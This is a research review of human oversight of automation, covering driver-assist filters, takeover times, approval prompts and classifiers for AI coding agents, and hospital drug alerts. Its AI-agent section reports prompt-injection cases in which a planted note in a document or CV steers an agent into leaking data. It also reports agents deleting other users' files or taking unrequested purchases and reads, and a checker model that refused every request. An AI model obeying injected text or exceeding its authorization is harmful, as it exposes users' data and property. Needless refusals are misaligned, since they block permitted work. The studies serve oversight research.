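The smooth filter intervened during 30.3 percent of the driving time, compared with 19.7 percent for the switch. But it changed the driver's inputs less, by an average of 0.184 compared with 0.305 for the switch. This measure combines steering, accelerator and brake, each on a scale from −1 to 1. If the averages cover only the moments when a filter was acting, the two filters made almost the same total change over a session ($0.303\times0.184\approx0.056$ and $0.197\times0.305\approx0.060$), but the smooth filter spread it over more time.

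Drivers with the smooth filter reported more control over the car, a smoother drive and greater satisfaction than those with the switch. Drivers with the switch felt less in control than they had in an earlier five-minute session without help. Choosing a filter by the number of interventions alone would have favored the switch, even though drivers preferred the smooth filter.

The unassisted drivers felt most in control. Their difference from the smooth-filter group was not statistically significant, and Oh and colleagues conclude that the filter does not compromise the driver's control. That conclusion is too strong, because a comparison of groups of 25 and 29 people could easily miss a modest loss in the sense of control. The results do support using a smooth filter rather than a late switch.

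The evidence on automation surprise is weaker. Drivers rated the switch as less predictable than the unassisted group rated an assistant, although that group had none. The questionnaire also measured predictability with only two statements, one positive and one negative, and people's answers to them were barely consistent. The reliability score was 0.175, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

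Drivers with the smooth filter left the track significantly less often than drivers with no filter, and they had almost no failures of any kind. They also had fewer collisions than either of the other groups, but these differences were not significant. The smooth filter and the switch did not differ significantly in how often drivers left the track. Compared with the switch, the smooth filter therefore improved drivers' experience with no measurable change in safety.

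Oh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the unclear collision result. First, they had not trained the monitor against an opponent trying to cause a crash, because a filter prepared for that would never let anyone overtake. Second, many participants overtook at reckless speed in unsuitable places and slid off the track before hitting anything, which may have kept collisions low without a filter.

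### Driving without the filter again

After the ten-minute session, everyone drove for another five minutes without help. Drivers who had relied on a filter might have learned less about the track. The unassisted group's average lap time improved from each session to the next. Both filter groups were fastest with the filter, slowed down without it, and finished slightly behind the unassisted group.

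None of these differences was significant. Lap time is also an indirect measure of reliance, because drivers who know the protection is gone may slow down as a precaution. The pattern fits Bainbridge's argument that automation takes away practice, but ten minutes is a short time to become dependent on the protection.

### Steering against automation that fails

In the racing simulator, the filters were mostly right and the driver needed correcting. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, studied a case where the automation made the mistake. At Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, they had an automated car steer towards a motorcyclist without warning, so that only the driver could prevent a crash.

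The 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push against their hands. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a country road and overtook slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. Participants could steer but not brake. They each completed eight automated trials of just under two minutes, and in every trial the automation behaved as if one of the motorcyclists were not there.

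In half of the trials, the driver and the automation shared the steering, and the car followed their combined force on the wheel. In the other half, they traded it. The automation stopped steering if the driver turned the wheel with a torque of more than 0.2 newton metres, about what a small apple hanging from the rim would produce. It gradually resumed once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for over a second.

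| Measure | Shared steering compared with traded steering |
|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure | Shorter |
| Smallest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer |
| Driver's strongest push on the wheel | Weaker |
| Number of times the driver intervened | Higher |
| Conflict between the driver's and the automation's forces | No significant difference |
| Jerkiness, rate of steering corrections, distance from the planned path | No significant difference |
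| Felt control, understanding of the car and sense of working together | Higher, in an exploratory analysis |
| Crashes | No count given |

Shared steering seems to have kept drivers more ready to act. The difference in reaction time was large, at 1.3 standard deviations, but the researchers detected responses differently in the two modes. They recorded a response in traded steering when the driver's push took authority away from the automation, and in shared steering when the driver and the automation began to push against each other. Part of the difference in both reaction time and the number of interventions may therefore come from the measurement.

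The time to collision doesn't have this problem. It was about a third of a standard deviation longer with shared steering, a modest effect. Without the number of crashes, we can't tell whether the extra time prevented any collisions with the simulated motorcyclists.

George and colleagues expected less conflict at the wheel when drivers shared the steering, but they did not find it. However, the more the automation pushed against drivers, the less they felt that the car understood their intentions. In both modes the car followed a recorded path and never adapted to the driver, so a sense of cooperation can apparently come from how the wheel feels.

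Drivers' written comments help explain why they preferred shared steering. Some disliked the abrupt changes of authority with traded steering and the effort of readjusting afterwards. With shared steering, they valued being able to correct the car at any time with little force. However, one participant felt forced into certain moves by shared steering and therefore less responsible for them.

The drivers' ratings are a poor guide to safety. George and colleagues predicted 15 links between behaviour and ratings, and the data confirmed one. They expected people who reacted faster to feel more in control, but found the reverse. They suggest that an early reaction needs only a small correction, which the driver may barely notice, while a late reaction needs a large, memorable one. Complacency could also make confident drivers slow, but this would not explain why shared steering produced both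 faster reactions and higher ratings of control.

Both modes were deliberately simple. The traded mode made no sound when authority changed, so a better interface might have narrowed the gap. The comparison is also only loosely similar to the one between voluntary and forced handoffs, because drivers in both modes could overrule the car at any time.

### What a takeover time measures

The driver in the Delft experiment received no request to take over. Many automated cars signal one with a sound, a message or a vibration when they approach a situation they cannot handle. The driver then has to move hands and feet back to the controls, in addition to noticing, understanding and acting, as in the earlier time formula. Researchers usually measure the time from the request until the driver first steers or brakes, commonly defined as 2 degrees of steering or 10 percent of the brake pedal's travel.

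*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Participants who had to brake at the sight of a bright red stop sign took less than a second. The slowest average came from drivers who had received a 60-second countdown and saw no need to hurry.

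Zhang and colleagues used these data to build a statistical model that separates the influences on takeover time. In their baseline, the car lets its driver stop watching the road and then requests a takeover with a sound. The driver is doing something visual, such as watching a film on a fixed screen, and a collision is no more than about eight seconds away. Each of the other rows changes one condition.

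| Condition | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| Request also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| Driver has no visual task | 1.95 s |
| Driver has to allow for other road users | 2.58 s |
| Request makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Collision is 8 to 15 seconds away, or a milder risk | 2.75 s |
| No collision in prospect, or at least 15 seconds away | 3.43 s |

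The 1.8 seconds allowed for the inattentive driver in the wall example was therefore slightly too short. If the driver needs 2.15 seconds, the car has to make its request about 45 m from the wall rather than 40 m, or 53 m if the driver is holding a phone. These figures are averages, and they may be too long for someone driving by hand, whose foot is already near the pedals.

The delay depends on the kind of distraction. Holding a device delayed drivers by 1.33 seconds on average in experiments that tested this directly, more than twice the effect in the model. A visual task without a device delayed them by only about 0.3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues point to separate work in which drivers spent longer moving their arms back into position than noticing and understanding the request. If this holds generally, a faster alarm will do little to speed up a driver who first has to put down a phone.

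### Fast takeovers and good ones

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. In direct comparisons, a longer deadline added 1.35 seconds to takeover time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how quickly people can respond from how quickly they want to. A driver with ten seconds to spare may sensibly check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the wheel. A short takeover time can therefore simply mean that the situation was dangerous.

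Sekadakis and Yannis's *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* covers 51 studies. Quicker takeovers were associated with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. This doesn't mean that taking over quickly causes crashes, because an emergency can lead to both.

The two meta-analyses disagree about how urgency affects takeover time. Sekadakis and Yannis associate urgent requests with takeover times about 37 percent longer, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that urgent situations shortened them. They also disagree about traffic, which lengthened takeovers in the older analysis and shortened them in the newer one. The results on urgency may differ because of how it was defined, since a request can sound urgent when no collision is imminent. Until this is resolved, designers should not assume that a more alarming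 alert will make drivers take over faster.

Time also affects what drivers decide. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (*Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, 2025) asked 315 people how much they would gain or lose from choices such as following a car's advice to avoid a collision. In simulators, they then gave other drivers advice from an imperfect automated car and compared each decision with the best one according to those ratings. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds, their choices came close to the best. With less time, they tended to make the same cautious choice, such as swerving, whatever the car advised.

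Drivers can use the knowledge that a system is often wrong only if they have time to think. Under greater time pressure, the probabilities of overriding a right intervention ($r_r$ in the earlier formula) and a wrong one ($r_w$) may move closer together, which would weaken the case for allowing overrides. However, the optimum in these experiments was based on people's stated preferences, not on accident counts.

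### Hands on the wheel

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) argue that the takeover should be counted from the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, not from when the driver takes hold of the wheel, even though a car can easily detect the latter. In support, they cite experiments in which the time to get hands and feet ready hardly varied between situations, perhaps because it is close to a reflex. Understanding the traffic depends much more on the situation.

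Even when the driver has started to act, it can be too early for the automation to release control. Drivers in these experiments often had seven seconds to take over, and most started to act well within that time. Yet Liang and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers with seven seconds had little awareness of what was around them. A person can turn the wheel two degrees in response to an alarm without having looked in the mirror. If the automation releases control at that point, the driver does not yet know whether the next lane is free.

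Liang and colleagues propose dividing the warning period into two parts:

$$T_{\text{warning}}=t_{\text{takeover}}+t_{\text{buffer}}$$

The car would predict $t_{\text{takeover}}$ from the road, the traffic and sensor data about the driver. The buffer would then give the driver time to assess the situation and steady the car. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.0 seconds from ten experiments that recommended a warning period. So most of the time drivers need comes after they have started to act.

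The recommended periods ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. A longer period is not always better, because a driver who sees no reason for an early request may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. In one experiment, seven seconds was suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. A car that adjusts the timing to the driver could avoid warning too early or too late, but it would have to predict the driver's takeover time, which varies widely between people. Heart-rate sensors and other measures of mental state are still too unreliable to depend on.

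### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems. According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, these systems steer, accelerate and brake for long periods on motorway-type roads without further commands from the driver. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, it brings the car to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. The driver can override the system at any time.

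Ten seconds looks adequate for a typical driver. It is more than three times the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds and a little more than 8.65 seconds, the sum of Liang and colleagues' two averages. Slow drivers have less to spare. Liang and colleagues list an experiment in which older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one in 80 would take more than ten seconds even to begin. However, those drivers had at least 15 seconds and might have responded faster if they had been given only ten.

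A driver who takes over late does not necessarily crash, because the system is still in control and can stop the car. The ten seconds are for problems the car can detect in advance, such as the end of the motorway, not for sudden emergencies.

At higher speeds, a car must detect problems from farther away to give the driver the same warning time. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists the amendment that raised the maximum speed of these systems to 130 km/h, at which a car covers 361 m in ten seconds. If a problem lies beyond the range of its sensors, the car needs a map or a message from other vehicles to give the driver the full ten seconds.

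The regulation also requires the car's own displays to stop showing films and other distractions as soon as the demand begins. It does not turn off a phone in the driver's hand, which causes a longer delay than the displays do.

### What a simulator leaves out

Nobody in these experiments could get hurt. When a racing driver crashed, the software put the car back on the track. Participants may therefore have taken risks they would avoid on a road, or felt less need to respond quickly. Only five of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. They think simulators are more reliable for finding the direction of an effect, such as the delay caused by using a handheld phone, than for measuring its size in seconds.

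Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars reported by four manufacturers, less than half the average in the experiments. But those drivers may have been watching the road, whereas many participants in simulators were reading or playing with a phone at the researchers' request.

Simulators also present danger far more often than real driving does. The Delft drivers met eight failures in about 14 minutes of automated driving, after the researchers had told them that the automation might cause collisions, whereas an owner might drive for years before meeting one. Expectation affects response times, since drivers in the combined experiments responded one second faster to their second takeover than to their first. Most of the experiments tested each person under several conditions, so many of the published times come from people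 who had just practised.

The averages also leave out some of the worst cases, because participants who never responded had no takeover time to include. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis cannot predict how often these occur. Small samples make rare reactions even harder to estimate. If none of 83 people showed a certain dangerous reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even if none of all 4,556 participants showed it, the rate could be as high as one in 1,500, which would matter greatly in a fleet of a million cars.

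None of these sessions lasted long enough for habits to form. After months of smooth corrections, a driver might brake later because the filter always helps, or stop noticing the filter. Someone who has had many needless takeover requests might respond to them without looking up. George and colleagues call for longer studies for this reason, and add that manufacturers may update the automation while drivers are still adapting to it. Drivers could then be left with habits suited to an earlier version of the system.

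## Trials of approval prompts and hard stops

A hard stop blocks an action and offers no easy way past, unlike an approval prompt, which lets the user allow the action. Prompts fail if people stop reading them, while a hard stop can wrongly delay someone who has a good reason to go ahead. Researchers have tested prompts on users of AI agents and hard stops on clinicians prescribing drugs. Some participants answered dozens of prompts or worked with an alert for months, so these studies can show how responses change with repetition.

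### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic tested how well people catch a dangerous command in Claude Code's prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

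The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both a tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers tended to miss the same dangers as the classifier. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, rather than six.

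Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed the same. This looks like alert fatigue, although Anthropic does not report whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least from the start. Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early on.

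Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it work longer without interruption. The testers also had no code or passwords of their own at risk. Developers working on their own projects might read prompts more carefully, or less carefully after months of seeing them. The day after Anthropic published the results, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that people tire of approving actions but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

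The experiment also measured only one kind of error, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The 0.4 percent rate of needless blocks mentioned earlier comes from a different set of actions. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10 percent of sessions included at least one block, but Anthropic does not report how many of those blocks were needless. Anthropic said in its earlier account that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully.

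### Approving by habit and avoiding prompts

Anthropic reports that people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of prompts. The planted command is better evidence because everyone should have refused it.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do object when a question concerns the direction of the work. They may read plans more closely than prompts, or they may disagree with more of them.

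Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that pre-approves some shell commands. Many of these rules are the broad kind that auto mode suspends. For these users, the classifier often adds a check where there was none.

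*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A system that turned repeated approvals into permanent permission could therefore give an agent powers its user never meant to grant.

Skipped and uninformative prompts also appear in reports of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the action went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. These reports cannot show how often prompts prevented damage, because people rarely report near misses.

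### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a 10-point scale, as deleting rows from a live database would. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

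These percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the pipeline flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in about 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Auto mode's apparent advantage reverses whenever the pipeline flags its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic does not report the flagging rates. Users also chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

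### When the user never stated the limit

By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), published that month, reports an independent test of the automatic checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The results were much worse than 89 percent.

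The test used 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, with requests that deliberately left some limits unstated. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent tried to delete another user's files, and the checker approved the deletion.

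Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 forbidden actions its agent proposed, or 54 percent. Qwen Code's checker approved 80 percent and Codex's approved 93 percent. The checkers also blocked 10 to 37 percent of permitted actions. None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the missing limits to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again. They also repeated the test with the original requests, which gave slightly different rates from the first run:

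| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the broken rule appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no checker could have applied it. The user might have known the rule, so asking them can help if the prompt shows whose files the agent is about to delete. Anthropic's experiment could not show this benefit because its planted commands were clearly dangerous.

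The test also shows why needless blocks matter. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's checker a stronger model, it missed one forbidden action instead of ten. But the model had refused all 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, no agent proposed a forbidden action. However, the researchers took the limits from the answer key, so the list was complete and correct, while ordinary users would probably forget some limits. The tasks were also deliberately ambiguous, so the miss rates don't apply to everyday work.

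### Prompts that explain the consequences

A better approval prompt can help people notice dangers that a single command doesn't reveal. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a document leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what went into the file.

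Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
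| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", may have helped more than the log did, but statistically adjusted estimates ranged from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When the danger depended on several steps together, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version.

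The fullest prompt took about twice as long as the shortest and led to more refusals of safe requests. These drawbacks matter more when danger is rare. If the same rates applied to 1,000 prompts with only one dangerous request among them, the fullest prompt would add about 58 needless refusals and almost five hours in total, while preventing only about 0.3 more dangerous actions. This estimate is rough, because half the requests in the trial were unsafe and people would probably approve more readily if fewer were. Still, detailed prompts seem better suited to a few risky actions than to every command.

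In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 303 people working with agents that attackers had manipulated, for example through a hidden note in a job applicant's CV. Only 8.6 percent noticed an attack. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because they made it seem more transparent. Li and colleagues found that effective warnings interrupt the work and are easy to check.

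### Fewer prompts and standing rules

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people more likely to refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

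Some participants approved every action themselves. Others had an automatic reviewer that allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participant. The rest wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, such as spending money and deleting things.

| Average result | Approving every action | Automatic review first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
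| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The automatic reviewer sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so every failure to block one was a person's decision. Participants with the reviewer saw 44 percent fewer prompts than those asked to approve every action, but they blocked slightly fewer of the unrequested actions. The study took only about 11 minutes on average, so it cannot show whether fewer prompts would help after weeks of use.

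Standing rules protected people least. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was about to act. They then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions it asked about. Some had changed their minds, and participants approved 24 of the 56 such actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Participants in all three groups still reported a high degree of control.

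An unrequested action isn't always unwanted, since someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may have decided it is a good idea. Yan also added participants to the group with standing rules after the original random assignment, although the result was similar without them. After correction for multiple comparisons, that group still differed significantly from the group that approved every action, but not from the group with automatic review.

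### A nearly unavoidable block on two drugs

Researchers have tested a much stronger barrier in hospitals. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. In a randomised trial that Strom and colleagues published in 2010, the ordering computers at two Philadelphia hospitals blocked prescriptions that combined the two drugs. Strom and Schinnar (2011) explain how it worked in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*.

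The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly resident physicians, to the new block or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned about the risk. The block told anyone ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first. A clinician with an urgent need for the antibiotic had to phone the pharmacy. Clinicians could override the block on screen only by stating that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia, which they did seven times.

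Success meant that the clinician did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57 percent). In the comparison group, it happened in 20 of the 148 cases in which the alert would have appeared (13.5 percent). The block clearly changed behaviour, but the size of its effect is less certain. The 194 alerts involved only 55 clinicians, and a pharmacist's call could have changed a prescription after the ten minutes.

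The measure may also have missed some successes. HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* reports that 78 of the 83 reorders after the block were for warfarin. The alert had told these clinicians that their warfarin order would go through once they stopped the antibiotic. Some may have stopped it before reordering, and the trial would still have counted them as failures.

The success rate was highest in the first three months and then fell steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. So even a nearly unavoidable block may lose some of its effect as people get used to it.

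The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because treatment was delayed or missed for four patients in the group with the block. One received the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two received warfarin one and three days late. The researchers found no infection or clot that these problems could have caused. According to Penn Medicine, the board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical.

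The block led to about 85 more successes among the 194 alerts than if those clinicians had responded as the comparison group did, or about 21 for each patient whose treatment went wrong. By this rough estimate, the block was worthwhile if the average success prevented more than about a twentieth of the harm caused by one of those failures. Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because the trial did not establish how much bleeding the block prevented.

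The researchers found the four cases because they checked for unintended consequences every month. Few trials report anything similar. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 randomised trials of software that advises clinicians. Only three reported ongoing monitoring of how the software performed, and fewer than half measured a clinical outcome. Of the 80 trials with alerts that interrupted clinicians, 19 included a hard stop, but Chen and colleagues counted any alert that required a response before the clinician could continue as a hard stop, a much lower barrier than a phone call.

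After the trial, the Philadelphia hospitals had pharmacists call about this drug combination. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for a good reason such as HIV.

### Fewer alerts, or alerts for pharmacists

Hospitals can also show clinicians only the most important alerts. Making every alert easy to ignore is not a well-tested alternative. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that randomised trials supported only alerts that interrupt the prescriber.

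A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested alerts limited to drug combinations that were dangerous in intensive care. The units switched to the new alerts at different times, in random order. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review which summarises the results, reports that among 9,887 patients, the new alerts reduced the use of high-risk combinations by 12 to 14 percent. Staff also monitored more of the remaining combinations properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care. But four of the units had not used drug-interaction alerts before, so the benefit didn't come only from removing unnecessary alerts.

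Tiered alerts keep the less serious warnings but make the dangerous ones look or behave differently. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues in which clinicians accepted 100 percent of the most severe alerts with tiers and 34 percent without them. The comparison was not randomised, so the hospitals may have differed in other ways. The 100 percent rate may also mean that the system gave clinicians no way to refuse, in which case the result would show the effect of a hard stop rather than of clearer warnings.

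Another option is to send the alert to a pharmacist, who can investigate before interrupting the doctor. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of alerts in pharmacy computers, includes a randomised trial of alerts to pharmacists about patients whose laboratory results made a drug or dose unsuitable. The share of inappropriate prescriptions was 33 percent with the alerts and 49 percent with usual care. In a separate before-and-after study, pharmacies dispensed dangerous pairs of drugs at a 31 percent lower rate after alerts began. Neither study compared alerts for pharmacists with the same alerts for doctors, so they don't show who handles them better.

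Pharmacists can also review alerts that doctors have already overridden. At a large teaching hospital described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2 percent of the overrides they reviewed, and doctors accepted 79.2 percent of these recommendations. At these rates, pharmacists would have to review 1,000 overrides for doctors to accept about 25 recommendations. The study did not test whether the pharmacists' attention declined as well.

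## Records of alarms and overrides in daily use

Prescribing software usually logs every alert and what the clinician did next. Refineries log their alarms, and radar stations record how aircraft move after a collision warning. These records cover ordinary work over months or years, so they can show what people do once an alert is no longer new. But the logs seldom record the real reason for an override or whether the alert was right.

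### Four in five drug-interaction alerts

Clinicians override an estimated 79.8 percent of alerts about interactions between two drugs, according to a review of 44 studies, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025). The rate in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

The share of overrides that were inappropriate varied far more, from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent. At the average override rate, 1,000 alerts could lead to anything from about 26 to more than 700 inappropriate overrides, so the override rate alone is almost no guide to how many patients are at risk.

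Some of this variation comes from the type of alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The table shows the lowest and highest results from the individual studies, some of which differ from the ranges in the review's abstract.

| What the alert warned about | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
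|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug or a related one | 83–100% |
| Duplicate of a drug the patient already takes | 82–98% |
| Unusual dose | 44–89% |
| Interaction with another drug | 0–84% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for weak kidneys | 12–88% |
| Drug risky for older patients | 14–57% |

Clinicians who dismiss an allergy or duplication alert are usually right, so hospitals could probably remove many of these alerts. The results for drug interactions and kidney function are too mixed to support a general rule. The results also depend on how researchers choose their cases. The zero for interactions comes from an atypical sample of overrides in which clinicians had called the warning inaccurate.

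### How reviewers judge an override

Reviewers first write criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and earlier research. A pharmacist or physician then reads the patient's chart and the reason the clinician gave, and decides whether the override met the criteria. For example, "will monitor" can justify an override if guidelines accept monitoring as a safe response to that risk.

Reviewers within a study usually agree with each other, with kappa scores ranging from 0.79 to 0.97, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that they applied the same criteria consistently, but another hospital might have chosen stricter ones. Reviewers also depend on what the chart contains. Poly and colleagues point out that nobody had confirmed whether clinicians who promised to monitor a patient did so.

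Overrides judged inappropriate do seem to be more dangerous. In an intensive care study by Wong and colleagues, described in the review, there were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. However, only five of the 23 studies looked at harm.

Alerts may not improve care overall, even if overriding some of them is dangerous. Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* reports on a five-year study at five Australian hospitals, only some of which turned on drug-interaction alerts. According to Professor Baysari, whose team ran the study, the alerts did not reduce clinically relevant interactions or harm to patients.

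### Good reasons and bad habits

A high override rate may mean that clinicians have stopped reading alerts or that most alerts are unnecessary. Both seem to have been true at a large hospital in Alabama, where prescribers received 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023 and overrode 98.9 percent of them. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) compared these alerts with the patients' records.

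Only 9.7 percent of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70 percent of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52 percent they had received it after the hospital recorded the allergy. A doctor who knows the patient has tolerated the drug has a good reason to prescribe it again. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital might be able to suppress 52 to 70 percent of the alerts safely. The lower figure is more cautious because a dose given before the allergy was recorded might have caused it.

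But the doctors' choices hardly depended on this information. They overrode 98.9 percent of alerts when the patient had received the drug before, 98.8 percent when there was no record of earlier use, and 98.5 percent when the listed reaction could be life-threatening. Doctors also told the researchers that they often expect a false alert and choose a meaningless reason, such as the default option. The most commonly recorded reason, "Interaction noted, will take precautions", may therefore mean very little.

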